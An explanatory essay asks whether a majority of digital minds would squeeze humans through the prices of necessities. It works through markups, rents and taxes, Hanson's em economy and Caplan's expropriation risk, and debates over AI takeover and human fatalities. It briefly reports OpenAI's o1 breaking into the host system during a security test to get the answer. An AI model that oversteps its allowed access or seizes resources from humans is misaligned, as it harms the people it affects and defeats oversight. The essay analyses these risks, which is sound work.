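# Would a digital majority bother to squeeze biological humans through the price of food and energy?

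## The question and a worked example

A digital mind runs on computer hardware. It may be an AI system or an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Economists and AI researchers have asked what would happen to biological humans if such minds matched human abilities and then greatly outnumbered humans, and their answers tend to begin with wages. Training a human expert takes years, but as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), anyone with the hardware can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. An employer who can rent a copy for two dollars a day has no reason to pay a human more for the same work, and few humans can live on that. Human wages then fall towards zero as a share of all income.

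Humans would still own shares, bonds, houses and land at the start of this period, all of which can provide an income without work. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi calls people in this position "pure rentiers", meaning people who live only on income from property. The AI systems he imagines may not want to hire humans for anything, but they still respect human property because seizing it might disrupt capital markets in general.

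A biological human with income from ownership still has to spend part of it on *necessities*, meaning the food, energy, water and living space without which the human dies. In this imagined economy, nearly all the sellers and rival buyers of necessities belong to the *digital majority*, a population of digital minds that far outnumbers biological humans and earns most income. Would this majority, or some firm or group within it, raise the price of necessities? A *price squeeze* here means a rise in that price that moves human wealth to others or leaves humans unable to buy enough, whether or not anyone intends it.

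In a price squeeze, humans keep legal title to everything they own but pay more for food and energy. Outright seizure is a separate danger. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and captures all physical capital, but sets it aside because no policy on incomes would matter afterward. The question of a price squeeze also assumes that property rights hold.

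### Three ways a price can rise

Suppose a town has five competing bakeries, and a loaf of bread sells for $1, which is its *marginal cost*. That is the cost of supplying one more loaf, including the flour, heat and extra minutes of work, but not the oven, which the baker has already paid for. A baker who charges $3 will lose customers to the others. But the price could still rise to $3 in three different ways.

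If four of the bakeries close, the remaining baker has market power and can choose to add a *markup*, the part of a price above the cost of supplying one more unit. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Firms and markets for goods and services* gives the rule that firms with fewer competitors have more power to set prices and so earn higher margins.

How far the baker can go depends on the *price elasticity of demand*: the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. OpenStax's *Elasticity and Pricing* lists 2.27 for restaurant meals, 0.35 for gasoline, 0.20 for electricity and 0.12 for housing. So a 10% rise in the price of restaurant meals cuts the number sold by about 23%, and restaurants as a group take in less money than before. The same rise in the price of electricity cuts consumption by only 2%, and total spending on electricity goes up by nearly 8%. (These figures describe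 whole markets. A single restaurant or bakery with rivals nearby faces a far higher elasticity, because its customers can go next door without giving up the good.)

For a seller with no rivals at all, the most profitable price satisfies

(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

where p is the price, c the marginal cost and ε the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2.27 the markup makes up 44% of the price, so a meal that costs $10 to supply sells for about $18. At an elasticity below 1 the formula has no solution. The seller gains from every further rise, and goes on gaining until the price is so high that buyers do start to cut back. Demand for things people cannot live without is inelastic almost by definition, which is why a lone seller of food is a more frightening prospect than a lone seller of restaurant meals.

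The loaf could also reach $3 with all five bakeries open and competing hard. Suppose a chain of phone shops wants premises on the same street. Landlords raise every baker's rent by the same amount, and the bakers pass the increase on to their customers. This part of the price is a *scarcity rent*, which people pay because a resource such as land is limited and others would also pay for it. The landlords collect the increase, and the bakers earn nothing extra. David Ricardo gave the classic account in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Nobody pays to use land while plenty of it lies unclaimed, just as nobody pays for air, and rent appears only when the supply runs short.

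*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) presents a model in which automation can raise or lower the rent on a scarce resource, even under perfect competition among sellers of the automated good. These sellers charge only what the good costs to make, and people divide the rest of their money in fixed proportions between a resource in fixed supply and everything else. Total rent on the resource therefore rises exactly when total spending on the automated good falls. If automation halves the good's price and people buy 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less on it and spend some of the savings on the resource, which raises its rent. If they buy three times as much, their spending on the good grows by half and the rent falls.

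Finally, the town council could put a $2 tax on each loaf. No baker can undercut a tax that every baker pays, so competition doesn't protect buyers from it, and the money goes to the treasury. A rule reserving most of the town's electricity for other users could work the same way without raising any revenue. Unlike a markup, a tax or rule requires political power rather than market power, so a digital majority with votes could tax living space or farmland heavily even if no digital firm had any control over prices.

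### The reference economy

Arguments about a digital majority tend to rely on words like "tiny" and "vast", so this example uses numbers. Suppose the economy produces $100,000 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output as $118 trillion for 2025 and projects $126 trillion for 2026, so the imagined economy is about 800 times as large as today's, or very roughly a thousand times.

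Eight billion humans receive 0.1% of this income, a fraction called the *human income share* and written s. It comes to $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produced in 2021 or 2022, or $12,500 for each human. Ten trillion digital minds, 1,250 for every human, earn the rest, which is slightly under $10,000 each. The average human therefore has a slightly higher income than the average digital mind, and digital minds receive most of the total because there are so many more of them.

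Necessities cost each human $1,000 a year, on the assumption that rents on land, energy sources and other natural resources stay where they are today. This is a bare minimum. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day, or about $1,095 a year, and describes it as typically covering basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter. Eating well costs more: the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026) puts the average cost of a healthy diet at $4.28 a day in 2025, about $1,560 a year, for food alone. (Both figures are in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.)

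Suppose the price of necessities rises tenfold and humans keep buying the same amount, because they would die if they bought much less.

| | Total per year | Share of output | Per human | Per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human income | $100 trillion | 0.1% | $12,500 | $10.00 |
| Necessities at the starting price | $8 trillion | 0.008% | $1,000 | $0.80 |
| Extra payment at ten times the price | $72 trillion | 0.072% | $9,000 | $7.20 |

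The last column shows each total divided by the number of digital minds. A squeeze that costs the average human $9,000 out of $12,500 brings the average digital mind $7.20 if the proceeds spread evenly, which they may not. If a single firm of a million digital minds collected the whole $72 trillion, each of those minds would gain $72 million a year. So a small group of digital minds may have reason to squeeze humans even if the majority as a whole does not.

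If the price rose tenfold, the average human could still buy enough to survive and have $2,500 left, and would run out of money at 12.5 times the starting price. But someone who owns little and has a tenth of the average income, or $1,250 a year, can no longer buy enough once the price has risen by more than a quarter.

Growth makes the sums seem even smaller to the majority. If it took all $100 trillion of human income, its own income would rise by about 0.1%. An economy that doubles every year grows by that much in 365 × log₂(1.001) days, or about thirteen hours, so the majority would be permanently thirteen hours or so ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson considers an economy of brain emulations that might double every month, which would shrink the gain to about an hour. At the 3.1% growth that the IMF projects for 2026, it would be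 about twelve days.

All these numbers are illustrative, picked to make the arithmetic easy. Later sections change them, in particular the assumption that resource rents stay at today's level.

### Two reasons not to bother, and three replies

The simplest reason to expect no squeeze is that human wealth would be too small to be worth taking. An average digital mind earns $7.20 in a little over six hours. To get that sum out of humans, the majority would have to agree on a tax or a rule, draft it, enforce it and deal with the resistance. Any mind that worked on the campaign would spend its own effort while the gain went to ten trillion others. The majority might also worry about the precedent, since digital minds own property too and some of them will be poorer and weaker than the rest. If the human income share keeps falling as the economy grows, the possible gain becomes a smaller fraction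 of the majority's income every year.

A separate argument is that competition between sellers would protect humans, as it protects the townspeople with five bakeries. Suppose every supplier of food charged each human $10,000 a year for necessities that cost $1,000 to provide. A newcomer who charged $9,000 and won just 1% of the human market, 80 million people, would make a profit of $640 billion a year. Another newcomer could then charge $8,000, and the undercutting would continue until the price was close to cost. This requires only that some seller wants the profit, not that anyone feels goodwill towards humans. Digital minds that can copy themselves and learn a trade quickly might find it easier to enter a market than human firms do now.

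One reply is that the loss would be small each year but would add up over many years. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) observes that an outsider who wants a stake in new companies today may have to go through a pension fund, along a convoluted chain of ownership in which every middleman takes a cut. A *cumulative drain* is a loss of this kind, too small to matter in one year, that compounds into a large one. Suppose that fees, poor terms and slight overcharging reduce human income by 2% a year, and nothing else in the reference economy changes. In the first year this moves $2 trillion, or 20 cents per digital mind, and hardly anyone on either side has a reason to care. After 125 years the average human income has fallen from $12,500 to $1,000, which is just enough to buy necessities.

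Humans might also go hungry through indifference, without anybody deciding to charge them more. The reference economy spends only $8 of every $100,000 on human necessities, so a seed company or a shipping line could drop that business and lose almost no revenue. One way humans might struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that production turns so completely towards AI activity that nobody maintains the infrastructure and supply chains humans depend on. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a more detailed scenario, in which farming in region after region pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food supplies dwindle, and in some places pollution rises to levels that poison humans but don't harm machines. Machines kill some violent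 protesters, but most humans die of starvation and other side effects within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. Critch and Tsimerman class the outcome as unintentional.

The remaining reply, about land and energy, holds even if every seller is honest and every market competitive. Machines and crops both need land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities less affordable even while the economy produces more goods. If machines also get more value out of each acre or kilowatt-hour, owners have a reason to move those resources away from human uses. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* raises the same possibility of conflict between two parallel economies on one finite planet, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. In the reference economy, suppose that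 $200 of the $1,000 each human spends on necessities a year pays for the use of land and energy sources, and the other $800 for everything else. If those resource rents rise 59-fold while human income stays the same, necessities cost $12,600 a year, and the average human cannot afford them.

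## Humans as retirees in Robin Hanson's economy of brain emulations

The reference economy begins after humans' share of all income has fallen to 0.1%. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) begins earlier, when humans still own almost everything. Hanson calls brain emulations "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, an employer can talk to it and persuade it to do a job.

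In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson estimates that the typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it experiences nearly three years in a single day. A worker wants to learn one job and do it for perhaps a century of experienced time, but jobs and skills in this economy change about as fast as output doubles, which Hanson guesses is every month or so. An em therefore has to run fast enough to fit a century-long career into about a month.

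Copying an em costs little, so the number of ems can grow faster than the economy, and wages fall until they barely cover hardware, energy and cooling. Most ems work for at least half of their waking hours. Nearly all ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work.

Hanson gives two reasons for expecting the economy to double monthly. The first is that today's factories could reproduce their own mass within weeks or months. The second is that growth has sped up enormously before, from a doubling about every 250,000 years under foraging to every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He admits that this historical pattern rests on only a few data points. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review on Econlib, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expects zoning rules, shortages of natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks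 to prevent it, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

Speed also determines where ems live. A delay too short for a human to notice is a long wait for a mind running a thousand times faster, and two such ems have to be within about 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. So ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where computer hardware takes up about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport take up the other half. In a TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says that ems leave most of the rest of the Earth to humans because they aren't much interested in it. That would help anyone who buys food, at least until the em economy grows enough to push up rents on distant land too.

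Humans can't compete with ems for jobs and have to retire at once. As a group they can afford to, because they own most of an economy that doubles every month. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already predicted that wages would fall while total wealth rose. Caplan (2011), in a post on Econlib, accepted this much and summed it up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (Julian Simon argued that growing populations tend to become richer, and Thomas Malthus that they grow until they are back at bare subsistence.) But most people today own little apart from their ability to work, and Hanson warns in the talk that they may starve unless they acquire assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement beforehand. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he again advised people to prepare early, because the change could take as little as five years once it began.

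### Why ems might leave the retirees alone

The book's chapter on humans gives two reasons why working people today don't kill retirees and take their property. Doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everybody relies on, and working people have direct social ties to retirees. An em with savings or an employment contract depends on the same courts as a human shareholder, and might wonder whether its own group would be robbed next.

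Hanson acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, since workers today expect to retire but no em expects to become human. But ems also retire, because after a few subjective centuries at most, their minds become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. They can then live very cheaply at a slow speed, though they are about as helpless as humans among minds running a thousand times faster. Working ems who expect to retire this way have a selfish reason to keep institutions that protect the slow and the idle.

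Hanson offers these as reasons against theft and killing. They apply less well to a price squeeze, which breaks no contract and leaves legal titles intact. Em retirees would suffer from a markup on electricity, so working ems might resist one for their own sake, but they would not have that reason to resist a markup on wheat, which would hurt only humans.

Hanson has a separate reason to expect low prices. Competition among em firms drives out inefficient ones faster than it does now, and he expects the survivors to have larger market shares but lower markups than today's firms. However, most of their customers would be ems, who are poor, careful with money and very fast, so humans might not get the same low prices. If a human takes a week to notice an overcharge, a typical em seller has nineteen subjective years to profit from it, although a rival em seller has the same time to offer a better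 price.

### When human wealth would become too small to bother with

In the reference economy, the digital majority would gain only 0.1% by taking everything humans have. The gain would be far larger at the start of the em era, when humans own nearly all the capital. Caplan describes humans at that stage as "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". If humans held 90% of all wealth and ems took it, the ems would have ten times as much wealth as before.

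As in the opening section, the table converts each gain into the time ems would have to wait for ordinary growth to match it, here with all wealth doubling every month.

| Human share of all wealth | Increase in em wealth if ems take it all | Equivalent growth, calendar time | The same wait for a typical em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900% | 101 days | 277 years |
| 50% | 100% | 30 days | 83 years |
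| 10% | 11% | 4.6 days | 13 years |
| 1% | 1% | 11 hours | 14 months |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 hour | 6 weeks |

Trying to take humans' wealth would also harm ems, through conflict and damage to their own institutions. If the attempt were certain to succeed but set the em economy back by a week, ems would still gain if humans owned more than about 15% of all wealth. If the setback were only a day, that threshold would fall to about 2%. The argument that humans' share is too small to be worth taking therefore starts to apply later when the method is less disruptive, and a tax or a markup may be much less disruptive than a war.

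Hanson expects the human fraction of wealth to fall while total human wealth rises fast, but he doesn't quantify the fall. The book's chapter *Variations* adds that the top em clans (a clan is all the copies of one original human) slowly come to own a larger fraction of capital. For a rough idea of the timing, suppose humans own everything at first, and their wealth grows by 50% a month while total wealth doubles each month. The human share then falls by a quarter each month. It drops below 15% in the seventh month and below 2% in the fourteenth, and reaches 0.1%, the figure in the reference economy, after two years.

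On these numbers, human wealth stays worth fighting over for between six months and just over a year, which a typical em experiences as roughly 550 to 1,100 years. If the human share instead shrank by only 1% a month, humans would still own 79% of everything after two years. The em era may last no longer than that, in which case the argument that the human share is too small to fight over would never apply during it.

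### A small risk repeated a hundred times

Caplan's most serious objection concerns those centuries of em time. If ems live through millennia in one human year, he argued in the same review, many generations of them will each have a chance to expropriate humanity. He supposed that each generation has a 0.5% chance of doing so and put the total at around 40% per human year. He didn't state the number of generations, but 100 gives his result. The chance that a single generation leaves humans alone is 0.995, and the chance that all hundred do is 0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times:

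1 − 0.995^100 = 1 − 0.606 = 0.394

A hundred generations a year is a lot, since at a thousand times human speed each would last only ten subjective years. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there are 40 in a year and the annual risk falls to 18%. If it lasts for a century-long career, there are ten, and the risk is 5% a year, or just under 10% over a two-year em era. Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5% risk per generation either, which is only an example of a risk that sounds small.

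The calculation also assumes that the generations are independent, which fits Hanson's ems poorly. They reproduce by copying, so the fiftieth generation consists largely of the same thousand people as the first, with the same temperaments and many of the same memories. If the first generation didn't want to rob humans, that is some evidence that the fiftieth won't want to either.

Suppose that nine out of ten possible em societies would never expropriate humans, and the tenth has a 5% chance of doing so in each generation. Someone who doesn't know which kind will arise should put the risk in the first generation at 0.5%. Over a hundred generations the risk is about 10%, because nine of the ten societies are safe however long they last. Caplan's method compounds the 0.5% over every generation and gives 39%. It overstates the total whenever the risk is fixed but unknown.

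The risk might not stay fixed, though. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan argues that it would probably rise, because within a few generations ems would develop an identity and social network separate from those of humans. If the risk starts at 0.5% and grows by a fiftieth each generation, the total risk over a hundred generations is 79%. The risk could also fall, as courts and customs that have protected humans for centuries become harder to overturn. If it falls by a twentieth each generation, the total is only about 9%. The direction of change therefore matters much more than whether the starting risk is exactly 0.5%.

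Hanson answered that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that even if humans survive the year or two of the em era, he can say little about what comes next. Caplan replied on Econlib that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He wanted to know what was wrong with his calculation, which implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the em era. Hanson's later review of the dispute, Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, covers growth rates, docility and slavery, but doesn't return to the calculation.

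Hanson's answer describes his book fairly, but it doesn't rebut the calculation for the em era itself. The better reply there is that the generations aren't independent. Caplan doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile humans and that the resulting ems would pose no serious threat. His 40% figure assumes that ems are as human as Hanson makes them.

### The same reasoning applied to prices

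Expropriation has to succeed only once, while a high price can fall when a rival seller appears. But buyers don't get back the extra they have already paid, so even a temporary markup adds to their total losses.

Suppose that humans and the digital majority both earn a return r on their wealth each year. Humans spend a fraction c of their wealth, measured at what the goods cost to supply, and lose a further fraction m to markups. The majority spends a fraction c'. Human wealth then grows at the rate r − c − m, and the majority's at r − c'. Dividing one by the other removes r, so the ratio of human wealth to the majority's wealth changes in proportion to

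exp((c' − c − m)t)

where t is the time in years. When humans own only a small part of the total, this ratio is almost the same as their share. (The formula leaves out two things that would help the majority: the markups themselves, which are tiny beside its wealth by then, and any wages it manages to save.)

In the reference economy, a human who earns $12,500 a year from a 5% return owns $250,000. Losing 1% of this wealth each year to markups would cost $2,500, the same as if the price of a year's necessities rose from $1,000 to $3,500. The table shows how much of the original ratio remains after a loss of this size and after a difference in spending.

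| | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markups of 1%, equal rates of spending | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| No markups, humans spend 2 points more | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| Markups of 1% and humans spend 2 points more | 74% | 22% | 5% |

Fifty years of 1% markups reduce humans' relative position by 39%. Caplan's sum gives the same percentage because a hundred risks of 0.5% compound in nearly the same way as fifty losses of 1%. His figure, however, is a chance of losing everything rather than a certain partial loss.

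The second row should worry human owners more than the first. If retirees live comfortably and the majority reinvests nearly everything, the human share shrinks faster than it would under 1% markups, even though nobody is overcharged. An observer who saw only the falling share couldn't tell whether humans had been squeezed through prices or had spent more.

A falling share doesn't have to mean falling wealth either. Suppose that both groups spend 3% of their wealth each year and humans also lose 1% to markups. With a return of 5%, human wealth grows by 1% a year and is 2.7 times as large after a century. With a return of 3.5%, it shrinks by 0.5% a year, and only 61% is left after a century. Human wealth relative to the majority's falls to 37% of its starting level in both cases, so the return affects whether humans end up richer or poorer but not how far they fall behind. The opening section's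 example, in which a 2% drain brought humans down to bare necessities in 125 years, left out growth.

The two-year em example is more extreme. While the human share falls from 100% to 0.1%, human wealth multiplies about 17,000 times. That would cover even a large markup on food, unless the cost of the land and energy used to produce it grew as quickly. A human who owned no assets to begin with would not benefit.

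The loss to markups also depends on whether it accrues with calendar time, economic growth or em experience. At 1% per calendar year, markups take only 2% of human wealth over a two-year em era. At 1% per doubling of the economy, they take 21%. At 1% per subjective em year, humans would have less than 0.01% of their starting wealth left after one calendar year. Humans eat only so much in a calendar year, which limits how fast food markups can reduce their wealth. But investments trade at the speed of the market, so a human whose savings are with em fund managers could lose far more to fees and bad terms than to expensive food.

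### The landed aristocracy as a test

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares humans in an AI economy, who would own capital but do little of the work, with the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats seemed perfectly placed to profit from industrialization, because they owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, and in many countries they lost their position without any violence.

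Millidge gives several reasons. Factories earned much higher returns than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms that landowners didn't own. An aristocrat could have mortgaged the estate and bought a piece of every new business, but many founders started with a small loan, reinvested their profits and never needed much outside money. Even owners who did invest often had little control over the managers, who knew the business far better.

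The math is similar to that of the markups. If established owners lose 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically, and faster growth means more rounds per decade. Millidge guesses that established owners today capture less than half of the total value, far below the 99% in this example. But he expects human living standards to rise during such a transition, probably well above today's, even as the human share of the economy shrinks.

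England fits this pattern of relative decline without seizure. Its landowners kept legal title to their land, but imported grain more than halved the price of wheat between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, which lowered farm rents. The House of Lords lost its veto over most bills in 1911, and by 1919 the top rate of tax on inherited estates had reached 40%. Some families still stayed very rich. The Grosvenors, for example, owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, where the new economy created demand for land.

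England is also a favorable example. Revolutionaries in France and Russia confiscated aristocratic estates, so a fair account of what happens to old owners has to include confiscation as well as gradual decline.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that democracy spread more through competitive pressure than through moral enlightenment. He says countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. If he is right, aristocrats lost control partly because states came to need other people more. Human owners in a digital economy would be in a similar position, since they would supply neither the workers nor the soldiers. That makes taxation, such as the English estate tax, look like a bigger threat to them than sellers conspiring to raise prices.

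The analogy is weaker as a test of the price squeeze, because English landowners sold food and suffered when it became cheap, while human retirees would buy food and suffer if it became expensive. In that respect, retirees look more like the tenant farmers in Millidge's account. Feudal landlords could charge tenants nearly everything they produced beyond what they needed to survive, because every tenant needed land and a field's yield was easy to predict. Landlords found a factory owner's profits much harder to estimate, so the factory owner kept more of them.

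A human's need for food is at least as predictable as the yield of a field, and sellers who acted together could easily work out how much each human could pay. But Millidge notes that landlords in the industrial age competed for tenants, so they could charge only the market price.

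## Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of sparing Earth's sunlight

In Robin Hanson's economy, humans become less tempting to rob as their share of wealth shrinks. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes a natural extension of this idea, that a rich enough digital majority would keep humans alive because doing so would use almost none of its wealth. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He is responding to a claim, popular with people who want to build AI as fast as possible, that superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

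Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth freezes unless they leave a gap for it, which means giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight they could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he felt like it, but a stranger who asks for the money will probably get nothing. Whether Arnault pays depends on whether he wants to, which has very little to do with the size of his fortune.

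### How small the cost is

Earth has a radius r of 6,371 km and orbits at a distance d of about 149.6 million km. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth's share of the light is the area of a disk of radius r divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one part in 2.2 billion, and the same fraction of $170 billion is indeed $77. An economy that doubles every year grows by that fraction in a fiftieth of a second.

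Keeping only the humans alive could take even less energy. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares note that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion humans need 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On Arnault's scale that is about a thirtieth of a cent, though the true figure would be higher because growing food takes far more energy than the food contains.

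Leaving a real gap would take more than giving up Earth's share of the light. Collectors between Earth and the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the builders would have to work to keep a gap in line with it. As the supplement also points out, infrared radiation from the collectors would cook Earth unless the builders aimed it elsewhere. The gap would also have to be wide enough for the Sun's whole disk to be visible from Earth. If all the collectors were at Mercury's distance, that would require a hole about 430,000 km in radius, which would let through about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light. This raises Arnault's bill to $2.3 million unless other collectors farther out catch the light that misses Earth. He could still afford it, and the higher price doesn't change Yudkowsky's point.

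Yudkowsky also has to explain why anybody would want the last of the sunlight. He claims only that some AIs would. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a server during a security test. The server failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system that hosted the test. It then launched a new copy of the server with a command that printed the answer.

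Persistence has limits, though. A comment under the essay points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gives points away late in a game it is sure to win, because DeepMind trained it to win, not to win by a large margin. Go programs trained to maximize their lead play much more aggressively. Investors judge a food company by how much money it makes, so it would probably behave more like those programs than like AlphaGo.

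### Whether humans could pay

Humans might offer to buy their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he can buy one elsewhere for much less.

Economists often answer with *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4 hours, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Both countries want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

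So trade saves Freedonia an hour. But if taking Sylvania's land would save it two hours, Freedonia does better to take it, and Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't rule this out. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (Sherrinford, 2024) explains that the theory compares trading with being left alone. The theory also assumes that both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade, which horses never could.

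Ricardo's arithmetic also assumes that the workers stay alive. Yudkowsky says it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. A human who earns $2 a day and needs $3 a day for food will starve, even though they are better off with the job than without it.

This is a good argument against relying on human labor, but a much weaker one against relying entirely on income from assets, because a rentier's money is worth as much to a seller as anybody else's. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but Sephora, which his company owns, will sell a stranger $77 worth of perfume.

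### What an indifferent AI would do

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace disputes the common view that powerful AI would have no reason to negotiate with humans when it could steal from them. Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) partly in response. He concludes that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them in the course of doing other things.

Soares argues that the Sun's much greater energy would not lead an indifferent AI to ignore Earth, because it can use the Sun and also burn the forests, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square meter of land releases about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight there. That gain is small and temporary, but such an AI has no reason to forgo it.

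Soares adds a reason unrelated to resources: humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the AI might not want a rival. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replies in the comments that guarding each human with several AIs would take few resources compared with feeding that human.

Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. According to a comment on Sherrinford's post, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million recently. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. Soares agrees that an AI with similar feelings about humans would spare them, but thinks that giving an AI even a little of that concern is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

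### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that Soares should compare quantities. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would then outweigh that gain. He also points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in.

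In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That is a tiny delay for a civilization that plans to use the resources of other stars for a very long time. He thinks preserving Earth itself would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Keeping humans alive in a shelter would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

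Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance that AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that slight motivation wouldn't be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that AIs would have this motivation and that it would be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, partly because the takeover itself might kill many of them. Christiano similarly estimates a roughly 50% chance of billions of deaths. Both are describing AIs that have seized power. The question of a price squeeze assumes that they haven't, but the arguments about cost and motive also apply where property rights hold.

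One commenter objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small fraction of your money on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means actually being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI that cares only about how all matter ends up arranged wouldn't be willing to do this.

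This disagreement depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to someone who is already rich. Suppose a digital mind values human survival as much as $50 of its own spending, and saving humans costs $77. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to it, it will refuse to pay whether it owns $170 or $170 billion. But suppose instead that the value of an extra dollar halves each time its wealth doubles, and that it was willing to pay $50 when it owned $1 million. It will pay the $77 once it owns $1.54 million, and up to $8.5 million once it owns $170 billion. So wealth makes a digital mind more generous only if it already cares a little about humans and values extra money less as it gets richer.

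Even then, a billionth may not buy much. In the reference economy, a billionth of all income is $100 million a year, or just over one cent for each human. Necessities cost $8 trillion at their starting price. If that cost stayed the same, the economy would have to double more than sixteen times before a billionth of its income could feed everyone. Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures are far too optimistic for an economy only 800 times as large as today's, because they describe a civilization that spans many stars.

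A digital majority as generous as Arnault actually is would do much better. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Arnault has donated around $100 million, about 0.06% of his $170 billion fortune. The same fraction of a year's income in the reference economy is $59 trillion, more than seven times the cost of all human necessities. But that money would help humans only if most of it went to them.

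Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, doubts that a future AI would spare Earth. Gwern's reply imagines humans begging GPT-100 to do so. The AI asks why it should favor them over GPT-99, GPT-98 and its other predecessors, who would want an Earth too. It notes that humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals and set aside land for national parks mostly where it was cheap. It adds that if it wanted humans for research, simulated ones would be better. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Arnault, whose whole fortune would pay for fewer than three billion gifts of $77, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on.

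Other commenters answered that humans do stand out, because they created AI and already live on Earth, so the AIs can't avoid deciding what happens to them. If the AIs gave a millionth of the Sun's output to charity, that would cover about 2,200 planets' worth of sunlight, so humans could be a fairly low priority and still get theirs. They would be at risk if there were millions of claimants, or if the donors preferred simulated humans. Soares also thinks that an AI with some concern for "something kinda like humans" would build an improved version of them. Supporting humans who want to stay biological would take more resources than many other forms of charity.

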